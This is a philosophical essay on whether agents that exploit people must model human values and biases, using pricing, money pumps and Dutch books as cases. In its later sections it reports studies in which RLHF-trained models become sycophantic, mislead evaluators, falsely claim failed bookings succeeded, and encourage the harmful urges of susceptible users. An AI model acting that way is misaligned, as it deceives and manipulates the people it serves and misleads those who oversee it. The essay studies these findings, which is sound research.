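# Whether instrumentally rational agents must model human values and cognitive biases

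## The argument and the terms it uses

An instrumentally rational agent chooses the actions it expects to serve its goals best, whatever those goals are. People make mistakes that an observer can predict, and an agent that acts among them may gain from those mistakes. This raises a question in the philosophy of agency about how much the agent must understand about people to do so. It might need to know what they value and where their judgement fails, or a record of their behaviour might be enough.

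Pricing is a simple case. A shop owner tries several prices and finds that those ending in 99 sell more. She doesn't know why, but she keeps them and her profits rise. Something similar happens in real shops. Chicago Booth's *Yours for Only $19.99* describes an experiment in which the marketing researchers Eric Anderson and Duncan Simester varied the price of the same item across versions of a women's clothing catalogue. Customers bought about as much at $54 as at $44, and significantly more at $49. The practice may have begun for reasons unrelated to psychology. *A meta-analysis on the effects of just-below versus round prices* (Troll, Frankenbach and colleagues, 2023) recounts a common story that the department store Macy's adopted such prices in the early 1900s to stop its clerks from stealing, since a clerk had to ring up the sale when a customer needed change.

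Researchers disagree about why the effect occurs. Anderson thinks customers know little about market prices and take a final 9 as a sign of a discount, which he considers rational given how retailers behave. The economist Avner Strulov-Shlain, in *More than a Penny's Worth*, attributes it to left-digit bias, the tendency to perceive $4.99 as much lower than $5.00. From scanner data on 3,500 products in 25 US chains, he estimates that buyers respond to a one-cent rise from a 99-ending price as if it were more than 20 cents. Troll and colleagues pooled 69 studies and found some support for both mechanisms. The average effect on purchases was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and it shrank, sometimes to statistical insignificance, once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The shop owner can ignore the dispute because, if her own customers buy more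 at $49, she does better at that price under either explanation.

### The argument

Put generally, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Exploiting a person requires choosing actions whose effects on that person serve one's own goal.
2. Knowing which actions bring which responses is enough for choosing such actions.
3. Knowledge of that kind need not label anything as a value, a bias or a bearer of moral status.
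4. So an agent can exploit people without representing anything as a value, a bias or a bearer of moral status.

Premise 1 does not require malice or any interest in the victim. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an artificial agent built to maximise a utility function will lie to people or manipulate them only if doing so raises its utility. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) support premise 2 in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, where they argue that an AI system with knowledge of how people behave can predict how they would react, and hence how best to manipulate them. They consider knowledge of human irrationality more dangerous still, because a system that has it can exploit people from the start.

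The argument depends heavily on two words in its premises. "Knowing", in premise 2, does not distinguish having knowledge from acquiring it. A complete table of every response to every action would be enough for an agent that had one, but nobody has one, so an agent in a new situation needs some other way to predict the response. "Label", in premise 3, leaves open whether the table could contain information about values and biases without labeling it as such.

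Exploitation means gaining from a predictable feature of another agent's choices in a way that causes that agent a loss. The exploiter can be unaware of the loss. It is hard to say whether the shop owner's customers lose anything. *If You Think 9-Ending Prices Are Low, Think Again* presents data in which prices ending in 9 are usually higher on average than other prices, so a buyer who takes the 9 as a sign of a low price may often overpay. Yet retailers also lower the prices of many popular goods to make them end in 99, and Strulov-Shlain points out in Chicago Booth's *Are You Ready for Personalized Pricing?* that buyers get some benefit from this. The shop owner cannot tell from her takings whether her own customers lose or benefit.

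Something can come at someone's expense only if they have something to lose. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. It is hard to credit the robot with any preferences, so it makes little sense to say that anyone exploits it. Anyone who calls a transaction exploitative has therefore already attributed preferences or interests to the person on the losing side, though the exploiter may not have.

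### Expected utility

Decision theorists usually state instrumental rationality as a rule: choose the action with the highest expected utility. For an action a,

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here s ranges over the possible outcomes, P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s if the agent does a, and U(s) is the utility of s, a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers it to the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. The expected utility of taking it is therefore 5 and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

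In the shop owner's problem, customers' choices play the role that rain played earlier. Suppose a dress costs her $30 and, of every 100 catalogue readers, 10 would buy it at $44, 14 at $49 and 10 at $54. The table gives her expected utility per reader for two goals. In one case she cares only about profit. In the other she also cares how much customers pay, and counts each dollar they pay above $44 as a two-dollar loss to herself.

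| Price | Chance of a sale | Profit on a sale | Expected utility, profit only | Expected utility, with concern for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $44 | 0.10 | $14 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| $49 | 0.14 | $19 | 2.66 | 1.26 |
| $54 | 0.10 | $24 | 2.40 | 0.40 |

The profit-seeker charges $49 and the considerate seller charges $44, even though they agree completely about how customers behave. Facts about people enter the formula through P, and the agent's own goals enter through U, so two agents can share every prediction and still act differently. An agent whose goal concerns people is a partial exception, because it has to know enough about them to tell a good outcome from a bad one, such as what they want if its goal is for them to get it.

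P(s | a) has to capture what the action does, and a mere correlation can mislead. Stores prefer to put sale signs on goods they have really discounted, and those goods sell well anyway. A seller who compared signed goods with unsigned ones would credit the sign with the work of the discount. Changing the price of one and the same item, as Anderson and Simester did, avoids this mistake. (Philosophers dispute how to define the probability of an outcome given an act, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the main definitions agree so long as acts and background states are probabilistically independent and the chance of each outcome is an ordinary conditional probability given both.)

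It also matters how finely the agent divides up the outcomes. "Sold" and "not sold" make what decision theorists call a small-world problem, a coarse version of one that would list everything the agent cares about. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, reports James Joyce's view that an agent is rational to use such a simplification to the extent that it has good reason to expect the full problem to have the same solution. The shop owner's version could fail this test, because customers who see too many sale signs in a store stop believing them, and a seller who counts only today's sales will overlook that effect.

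None of this determines which goals are worth having. On the reading Thoma describes, expected utility theory is about taking suitable means to one's ends, "whatever those ends may be", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls it a minimal account of rationality for the same reason. Some philosophers think rationality requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. His intention to press the button coheres with his aim, but on theories that tie reasons to what is of independent value, he still ought not to form that intention. The argument about exploitation requires only coherence, as does Bostrom's argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom equates intelligence with instrumental rationality, meaning skill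 at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and holds that more or less any level of it could accompany more or less any final goal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, lists the theory's main problems as infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot easily be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. The argument can still hold if the theory is revised considerably on these points, because it uses only the theory's distinction between what an agent predicts and what it wants.

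### Policies, world models, biases and moral status

A policy, written π, is the rule that gives an agent's action in each situation. "End every price in 99" is a crude example. Customers also have policies, whatever rules lead them from a price tag to a purchase. A world model is information that predicts how the environment, including people, will respond to actions. It supplies the probabilities in the formula, at each step when there is a series of decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the value of a policy π as the expected utility U of the courses of events that follow when the agent acts on π inside a model M of its environment. Because policy, model and utility have separate symbols, one can replace the utility function without changing the model of people. An agent can also follow a policy with hardly any world model, as the shop owner does when she repeats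 what has made money.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated norm of rationality. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias* discusses a book by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who gives the example of a biased coin. The coin departs systematically from the standard set by a fair coin, and without that standard it is just a coin that lands heads more often. Gorman and Armstrong likewise define irrationality as a deviation from a perfectly rational planner, the process that turns a person's values into actions. Behaviour alone does not reveal how much of it comes from the values and how much from the planner. In the pricing case, Strulov-Shlain's norm is that buyers should treat a one-cent difference as one cent, so buyers who react to it as if it were twenty cents are biased. Anderson's customers, who read the 9 as evidence of a bargain, break no norm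 so long as the evidence is good. Both explanations fit a jump in demand at $49, so sales figures can show a systematic pattern but not whether it departs from a norm.

Attributing moral status to a being also involves more than predicting its behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if and only if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. An animal has moral status, for example, if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, regardless of the effects on others. A seller who treats customers fairly because she correctly believes that cheated customers complain may have no view on whether customers matter for their own sake.

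### What "must" and "represent" can mean

Must an exploiter represent human values and biases? Both verbs in that question are ambiguous.

If "must" expresses logical necessity, an exploiter without such representations is a contradiction in terms, and one coherent example, however far-fetched, would refute the claim. "Must" can also mean necessary for a given level of competence. An agent might make small gains without such representations but need them for large ones. All of the retailers Strulov-Shlain studied used 99-endings, yet they priced as if the bias were much smaller than it is, and he calculates that they lost 1 to 4 percent of potential gross profits as a result. They lacked an accurate estimate of demand, which a better understanding of their customers' minds might or might not have given them.

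What a learning process will actually produce is a separate question, which neither logic nor the demands of the task can settle. Bostrom draws a similar distinction about goals, noting that a combination of goal and intelligence may be logically possible but not easy to build. Learning can miss something profitable. The rideshare company Lyft did not use 99-cent pricing until List, Muir and colleagues, in *Left-Digit Bias at Lyft*, found large breaks in demand at whole-dollar values, first in data from over 600 million sessions and then in an experiment on 21 million passengers. Learning can also produce more than a particular task requires. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that current AI systems, because their training begins with a vast amount of human-made content, plausibly acquire many human-like representations, including an understanding of what "honesty"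 means, which they could have without being motivated to be honest.

"Represent" has a weak sense in which a policy represents whatever an observer can infer from it. Strulov-Shlain inferred from retailers' prices how large a left-digit bias they were acting on, though perhaps no manager had ever put a number on it. This sense is easy to satisfy. Even the twitching robot, which plainly calculates nothing, fits the description of an expected utility maximiser, as *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* observes.

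A stronger sense of "model" requires an internal variable that drives behaviour. For example, a pricing program might store a figure for the drop in demand at each whole dollar, and changing that figure would change the prices it sets. The variable can affect behaviour even if it has no name or a misleading one.

The most demanding sense requires a concept that the agent uses in reasoning. A manager who thinks "my customers misread prices" can also ask whether they misread package weights, whether a clearer label would prevent the mistake, and whether they would be angry to find out. She needs some idea of what it means to read a price correctly, but the pricing program does not.

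The answer differs across these senses. Whether an exploiter could possibly lack the concept of a bias can be addressed with logic and a well-chosen example. Whether a highly competent exploiter could lack every internal variable that tracks what people want depends on how varied its tasks are and how it obtains its predictions. Learning what a system trained on human text contains requires examining its internals.

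## Exploitation by trial and error, with no model of the victim

### Money pumps and Dutch books

Decision theory has two classic schemes for taking money from people with inconsistent preferences or beliefs. Neither requires the exploiter to understand why the victims think as they do.

A money pump exploits someone whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and would pay $1 for each improvement. She starts with A. An exploiter gives her B for A and $1, then C for B and $1, then A for C and $1. After three trades she has A again and is $3 poorer, and the exploiter can start over. People can have such preferences without being foolish. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra lump of sugar but can taste two. She likes her coffee sweeter when she can taste the difference and prefers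 less sugar when she can't. So she prefers three lumps to one, two to three, and one to two.

A Dutch book exploits inconsistent beliefs. Suppose that someone who thinks a claim 60% likely will buy or sell, for 0.6, a ticket that is worth 1 if the claim is true. If she gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain, a bookmaker can sell her both tickets for 1.2, pay out 1 whatever the weather, and keep 0.2. If she gave each a probability of 0.4, he could buy both tickets from her for 0.8 and collect 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, whenever betting prices violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side.

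To run the pump, the exploiter has to know which swaps she accepts at a price of 1. To make the book, he has to know her prices for the two tickets and that exactly one ticket will pay. He needs no opinion about whether it will rain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this kind of loss with losses that depend on a bookmaker's superior factual knowledge. He may need some logical knowledge, though. Rain and no rain obviously exclude each other, but making book on other claims could require knowing a very complicated logical truth. He also has to sell her the tickets rather than buy them, because buying both from her at 0.6 would lose him 0.2 for certain.

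The pump can work with even less knowledge. Suppose the exploiter repeatedly offers a person one of the two items she doesn't have, chosen at random, always at a price of 1. If she ranks the three items consistently, she accepts at most two offers, after which she holds her favourite and refuses everything. If her preferences are circular, she always prefers exactly one of the two items she lacks, so she accepts about half of all offers and never stops paying. The exploiter would see only that some people keep buying, and it doesn't have to notice that their preferences are circular.

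### How victims can defend themselves

Suppose, however, that she knows all three offers in advance and knows that they stop as soon as she refuses one. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz works out what she would do by reasoning back from the last trade. She would accept the third offer, since she prefers A to C. Accepting the second therefore means ending up with A and 3 poorer, while refusing it leaves her with B and only 1 poorer, which she likes better. So she buys B and then stops, having paid 1 for something she prefers to what she had.

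Rabinowicz also found a money pump that this reasoning does not stop. The exploiter makes three offers whatever happens, and repeats any offer the victim turns down. She will accept the last offer, because it is an improvement and nothing comes after it. She will also accept the one before it, since refusing would only reduce the total number of trades by one. If she refuses the first offer, she will end up with C, having paid 2. If she accepts it, she will end up with A, having paid 3. She prefers the second outcome, so she makes all three trades even though she foresees the result.

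This reasoning assumes that she would trust herself to choose rationally later, even after an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, address that worry with decision problems in which the rational choice ends the sequence. In a version from *Money-Pump Arguments*, the exploiter first asks her for money. She pays to keep A because she foresees that refusing would start a series of offers that leaves her with C, and she prefers A minus the payment to C.

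The persistent exploiter doesn't need to understand any of this. It only has to make the next offer in the circle and repeat it until the victim accepts. In three offers, this policy earns 3 whether the victim is short-sighted or far-sighted.

Philosophers use money pumps to test whether the victim is irrational. They therefore forbid the exploiter to rely on knowledge that the victim lacks, since losing money to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality. A real exploiter is not bound by this rule and can hide the later offers. It also does not need to decide whether circular preferences are a bias. Rabinowicz doubts that being exploitable proves such preferences irrational, because a person may have good reasons for them, but the exploiter makes the same money either way.

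A victim can also refuse to trade, or notice the circle and revise her preferences. Refusals can be hard to predict from past acceptances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus home. He might accept either of two bets that cost 2 dollars each, but he won't take both because he might then have to walk. A bookmaker who had tested the bets one at a time would wrongly expect him to buy both.

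Money pumps are probably rare in practice. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that a money pump requires someone who knows the victim's preferences, wants to exploit the victim and has the means, such as goods to trade. Exploiters more often use economic power, threats, false information or a better understanding of the market. Money pumps still show that a list of the offers a victim will accept can be enough for exploitation, which leaves the question of how an exploiter gets the list.

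### Finding what works by trial

An exploiter can make offers and count the results. Suppose a swindler has two versions of a message that asks for money. Unknown to him, 5% of people respond to one and 8% to the other. How many people must he write to before he can tell which is better?

Statisticians answer this by fixing two risks. The swindler might accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when the messages are equally good (the significance level), and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). The usual approximation for the number of people per message is then

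n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two risks. The second bracket measures how much the response rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the gap between the two rates. With 1,055 people per message, the swindler can expect about 53 replies to the weaker message and 84 to the stronger. As with the shop owner's prices, the reason the better one works makes no difference. This is model-free learning, because he learns which message gets more replies and nothing else about the people who receive it.

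The swindler could also settle for less certainty than a researcher who wants to avoid announcing a false result, because picking the wrong message would lose him only some income. After he had tried each message on 100 people, the better one would be ahead about three times in four.

Small differences between messages take many trials to detect. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so telling 5% from 20% takes about 73 people per message, while telling 5% from 6% takes more than 8,000. A swindler who compared 100 new messages with an old one, at 1,055 people each, would write to more than 100,000 people. Even if all the messages were equally good, about five of the new ones would appear to differ from the old one by chance. Testing sequences of messages would take even more trials, because ten possible messages make 100,000 different series of five, too many for him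 to test separately.

Each failure must also do the exploiter little harm. About 1,970 of the 2,110 people in the original test don't respond, which hardly matters if each message costs almost nothing, but would matter a great deal if every failure brought a serious risk of arrest. Victims must keep behaving in much the same way while the exploiter learns. If recipients warn one another, the rates he measured last month no longer apply. A company like Lyft, with its millions of passengers, easily meets all these conditions. Someone trying to talk a particular guard into opening a door doesn't, because the guard will probably raise the alarm after the first failure.

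An agent with only one irreversible attempt cannot learn by trial and error on the victim, so it has to predict the response from other evidence. It can, for example, practise on a learned predictor of human choices, as researchers have done with artificial adversaries. The swindler's task is also unusually simple because each message either works or fails at once. A theorem on when competent agents must have learned a world model does not cover agents whose goals end after one step.

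### Selection as the exploiter

Exploitation can also arise without anyone running the trials. Some orchid flowers look and smell like female wasps. Male wasps try to mate with them and carry pollen from one flower to the next, wasting time and effort. Orchids know nothing about wasps. Plants whose flowers happened to attract more males left more offspring, and the resemblance improved over many generations. The conditions for learning by trial were all present: there were many attempts, a failure meant only that one plant produced no seeds, and the males could not easily stop responding to a scent that real females also have. The flower represents something about wasps only in the weak sense that a chemist could infer from it what a female smells like.

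Developers of language models set up selection on purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a program called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the answers it scores highly more common. The reward model is a narrow behavioural model of the raters that predicts their verdicts without marking any as mistakes. If raters tend to prefer answers that wrongly agree with the user, it learns to score those answers highly. Researchers call such agreement sycophancy.

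Selection can strongly favour answers that endorse a user's mistake, even without further training. Suppose one answer in ten endorses the mistake and raters always like those answers best. A system that draws 16 answers and returns the one with the highest score will endorse the mistake whenever at least one of the 16 does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

For training, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general formula. In an idealised version of the process, training multiplies the frequency of each answer by a weight that rises with its reward, and then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to one. If a share p of the answers to some question was sycophantic before, that share changes by

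p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average weight of the sycophantic answers, m₀ that of the others, and Z the average over all answers. Say 20% of answers are sycophantic and get a weight of 2, while the rest get 1. Then Z is 1.2 and the change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.2, or about 0.13, so the share rises from 20% to 33%. Every term describes answers and their scores. Human error can affect the outcome through the difference between m₁ and m₀, but the process doesn't have to identify it as error. The formula also implies that this kind of training can amplify sycophancy but not create it, since the change is 0 if no answers are sycophantic to begin with. If raters reward corrections more than agreement, the same process makes sycophancy rarer.

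### Experiments with human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training produces answers that deceive real people. Of two small models of the time, one chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 student programmers, who had ten minutes per program. These evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training.

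After the model was trained, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, and from 30% to 48% for programs. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. Those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence.

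*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, traces much of this to flaws in the set-up. In the reading task, the training software cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the correct answer. The reward model saw no story at all, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full text. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the evaluations with people, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

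The original result and the rerun are compatible. When correct answers are hard to produce and the judge cannot recognise them, they rarely outscore plausible wrong ones. If the judge can check the text, selection favours accuracy. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers, but it illustrates the conditions under which one would expect them.

For the programming task, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they first watched how evaluators worked. The evaluators ran an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers then rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. The model that misled the evaluators needed no description of their habits, because the researchers had modeled those habits themselves and built them into the reward.

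To measure how often real ratings favour misleading answers, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken opinion from the user, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score in roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Choosing the best-scoring answer from more candidates made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. They also cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a decline in a deployed model's behaviour to too much weight on short-term preference signals.

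But agreement is often the right response, so a study that counts all of it as sycophancy will overstate the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an automated grader judge whether the user's claim was valid. They applied it to three collections of human ratings and compared how often people preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often in all three, by 10.6 percentage points in a collection rated by crowdworkers, 8.6 in one with votes from users of a public website, and 1.5 in one that sampled people from five countries. The most common result in each collection was a tie.

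Much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with true claims. When the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, the website's voters still favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while the five-country sample slightly favoured disagreement. Training on human approval therefore rewards different behaviour depending on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge, rather than exploiting a single weakness that all raters share. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even if raters reward agreement only when it is deserved, a model might still learn that agreement is generally rewarded. The model would then mislead users even though the raters had made no mistake.

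### When the trained system tells people apart

So far the exploiter has treated everyone alike, but it can exploit people more effectively if it has information about individuals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Another language model simulated the users, because testing this on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Training found better-rated behaviour only through random variation, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, the chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their ticket when the booking system had failed, because they could not see the error and gave it good ratings. When the researchers filtered out conversations that a second model classified as harmful, the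 chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling.

In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges, such as the urge to take drugs. The researchers made only 2% of the users susceptible, meaning they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged their urges. The other users rewarded sound advice. After training, the chatbot encouraged the susceptible users' urges and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

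Even so small a group can matter. If a good rating counts as 1 and a bad one as −1, and users always rate as just described, sound advice for everyone earns an average of 0.96 and encouragement for everyone earns −0.96. Only a chatbot that treats the two groups differently can earn 1. Although the gain is small, training will reinforce this difference in treatment if something in the conversation reveals which group a user belongs to. Here the user descriptions did so, by implying that susceptible users were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The effect persisted in a version where the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

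This counts against the claim that an exploiter shaped only by feedback will form no representation of its victims. The trained chatbot gave different advice to two users whose histories were almost identical apart from their character traits. It must therefore have had an internal variable that changed with those traits and affected what it wrote, and in that sense it represented its users. The chatbot came to track susceptibility, which the ratings did not describe, because doing so raised its ratings and the text contained the cues. It may not have had to learn to recognise susceptible people from scratch, since it had already trained on a great deal of human writing, in which gullible people often appear.

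It is less clear whether the chatbot also used a concept of susceptibility in its reasoning. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it sometimes expressed a willingness to manipulate the user, nearly always claiming this was for the user's own good. This is unreliable evidence, because a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its answer.

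A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so training can favour only what works on average. Personalised assistants, however, can see a user's profile or past conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement from invented users. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while a long text with no personal content lowered it slightly. Some of the increase must therefore come from personal context in general, so a model that agrees more after reading a profile has not necessarily identified that user as easy to please.

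## Experiments that steer people with a model of behaviour alone

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) found it impractical to train their program, which they call an adversary, by trial and error on people, because people respond slowly and the training would have needed too many of them. Instead, they built a predictor from records of human choices, let the adversary practise on the predictor, and then tested the adversary on new people. The predictor is a behavioural model, with no separate parts for beliefs, values or biases.

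### Practising on a predictor

In the main task, a person picks the left or right square on each of 100 turns, then sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, but never learns what the other square would have paid. Psychologists call this a bandit task, after slot machines. The training data came from 484 people whose choices were already published in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019).

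Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a recurrent neural network to these records. Such a network carries a list of numbers from one turn to the next as a summary of the game so far. After each turn it takes in which square the person chose and whether it paid, updates the list, and gives a probability for each square on the next turn. Ten numbers worked best for this task. Training minimises

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ)

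Here aₜ is the person's choice on turn t and π(aₜ) is the probability that the network assigned to it, so π is an estimate of the person's policy. A turn adds 0.22 to the total if the network assigned a probability of 0.8 to the square she picked, and 1.61 if it assigned 0.2. The total depends only on how well the network predicts her choices, not on whether they were wise or what she wanted from them.

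The researchers then froze the network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning. Before each turn, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward, and it scored a point whenever the simulated player picked the target, a square chosen in advance. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, because otherwise it could simply always reward the target and never the other square. Dezfouli and colleagues compared 18 versions of the training and scored each version at several stages, simulating 2,000 games each time. Each score required 200,000 choices, which the simulated player made instead of volunteers.

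When a real person plays, the network updates its summary from her choices instead of simulating a player. The adversary uses that summary to place the next rewards.

The 157 new players chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The adversary had reached 76.4% against the network itself. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new players may have differed from the people who supplied the data.

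Simulated games show how the adversary does this. It first rewards the target square several turns in a row. Once the player has settled there, the adversary rewards the target only now and then, which saves rewards for later and hardly changes the player's choices. Meanwhile, it uses up the other square's rewards on turns when the player is unlikely to pick that square. If the player strays, the adversary rewards the target more often for a while. One simulated player tended to return to the target after an unsuccessful try of the other square, and the adversary put a reward on the other square on the turn right after each try.

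The timing of the other square's 25 rewards affects how many of them the player finds. If they all fall on turns when she has a 10% chance of picking that square, she will find 2.5 on average, compared with 12.5 if they fall on turns when she is equally likely to pick either square.

### The wrong model of the victim

These tactics might have worked on anything that learns from rewards. To check, Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary for players that follow Q-learning, a standard learning rule. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q of what each option pays. After an option pays r, which is 1 or 0, it revises the estimate for that option:

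Q ← Q + α × (r − Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, an estimate of 0.3 rises to 0.44 after a reward and falls to 0.24 without one. The player picks the option with the higher estimate more often.

The adversary for Q-learners used a different strategy and got them to choose the target 73.4% of the time. In the first half of the game, it placed a few rewards on the target and none on the other square, which was enough to keep the learner choosing the target 70 to 80% of the time. Towards the end, it used up the other square's rewards and rewarded the target more often to cancel their effect.

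The researchers then swapped the adversaries in simulation. The adversary built for people steered a network that imitated Q-learners to the target 55.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the adversary built for that network. The adversary built for Q-learners steered the network fitted to people to the target 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the adversary built for people. Each mismatched adversary's advantage over chance was less than a third of the matching one's.

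Dan and Loewenstein had found much the same in simulations with Q-learners. A fixed schedule of rewards optimised for Q-learning led them to choose the target option 64% of the time. A rule of thumb, which put all the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end, produced 55%. A schedule optimised for a different model of choice did slightly worse, at 53%. When the schedule could adapt to each choice, using the right model produced 70% and using the wrong one 52%.

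This method of exploitation therefore needs an accurate predictor of the particular kind of victim. The same optimisation procedure, run against the wrong predictor, produces an adversary that barely works. However, a predictor may not be the only way to get the necessary information. Dezfouli and colleagues mention an alternative, batch reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded interactions. They preferred a predictor partly because it helped them interpret what the adversary was doing.

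### Attention and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues tried the same method on two other tasks. In the go/no-go task, people press the space bar when they see a common symbol and do nothing when they see a rare one. The rare symbol appears on 35 of 350 turns, and the adversary could choose only which ones. It received the turn number and a count of the symbols so far, but no information about the person's responses. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare symbols came at random. The adversary placed more of them late in the task, when people in the training data were more likely to make errors. It still spread them out, presumably because a cluster would have kept people alert.

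This adversary needed its predictor only during training. With real people, it used a fixed policy and no model of them. In this it was much like the shop owner, except that its policy came from a simulation of people.

In each of the trust game's ten rounds, a person receives 20 units and decides how many to invest. The researchers triple the investment and give it to the adversary, which returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of what it received. The network learned from 232 people who had played against random repayments. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little at first, it returned up to 75% to encourage larger investments. The adversary earned significantly more from 209 new players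 than random repayments did.

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same network to train another adversary to make the two sides' total earnings as equal as possible. If a player invests 10 units, the adversary receives 30, and returning a third of that leaves each side with 20. If she invests fewer than 5, she still has more than the adversary, so no repayment can equalise the round. This adversary therefore also had to build trust early. With 155 new players, it left a smaller gap in earnings than random repayments or the selfish adversary did. Like the profit-seeking and the considerate seller, the two adversaries used the same predictions and differed only in their goals. Since both began generously, a player might have struggled to tell them apart in the first rounds.

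### Biases that nobody labelled

Dezfouli and colleagues write that the features of choice in the network can be seen as "distilled, implicit generalizations of the traditional cognitive biases". This can be read as a concession to the view that exploiters must represent biases. The network contains regularities of human choice, and the adversary's strategy depends on them, as the results with swapped opponents showed. If a model is an internal variable that drives behaviour, this exploiter relied on a model of human tendencies.

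But a tendency is a bias only if it departs from a norm. The network contains no norm, and nothing in the program represents a player's choice as a mistake. The network receives a smiley face as a number. If the players had been trying to collect sad faces, the researchers could have fitted the network in exactly the same way, and the adversary could have trained on it just as well.

Some of what the adversary exploited may not have been a mistake. A player who has rarely found a reward on the other square has decent evidence that rewards there are rare. She doesn't know that they appear mostly when she doesn't choose that square, but a perfectly rational player unaware of adversaries might not know that either. Dezfouli and colleagues leave the relation between the adversary's strategies and the familiar biases to future research.

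The network may also contain regularities that psychologists have not named. An earlier study, *Models that learn how humans learn*, fitted such networks to the choices of people with and without psychiatric disorders. The networks made few assumptions about how people learn, yet they predicted choices better than Q-learning models, including versions tailored to the task. They captured a mixture of processes that those models largely missed. An adversary could exploit such a regularity before anyone had described it.

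### Models against psychological insight

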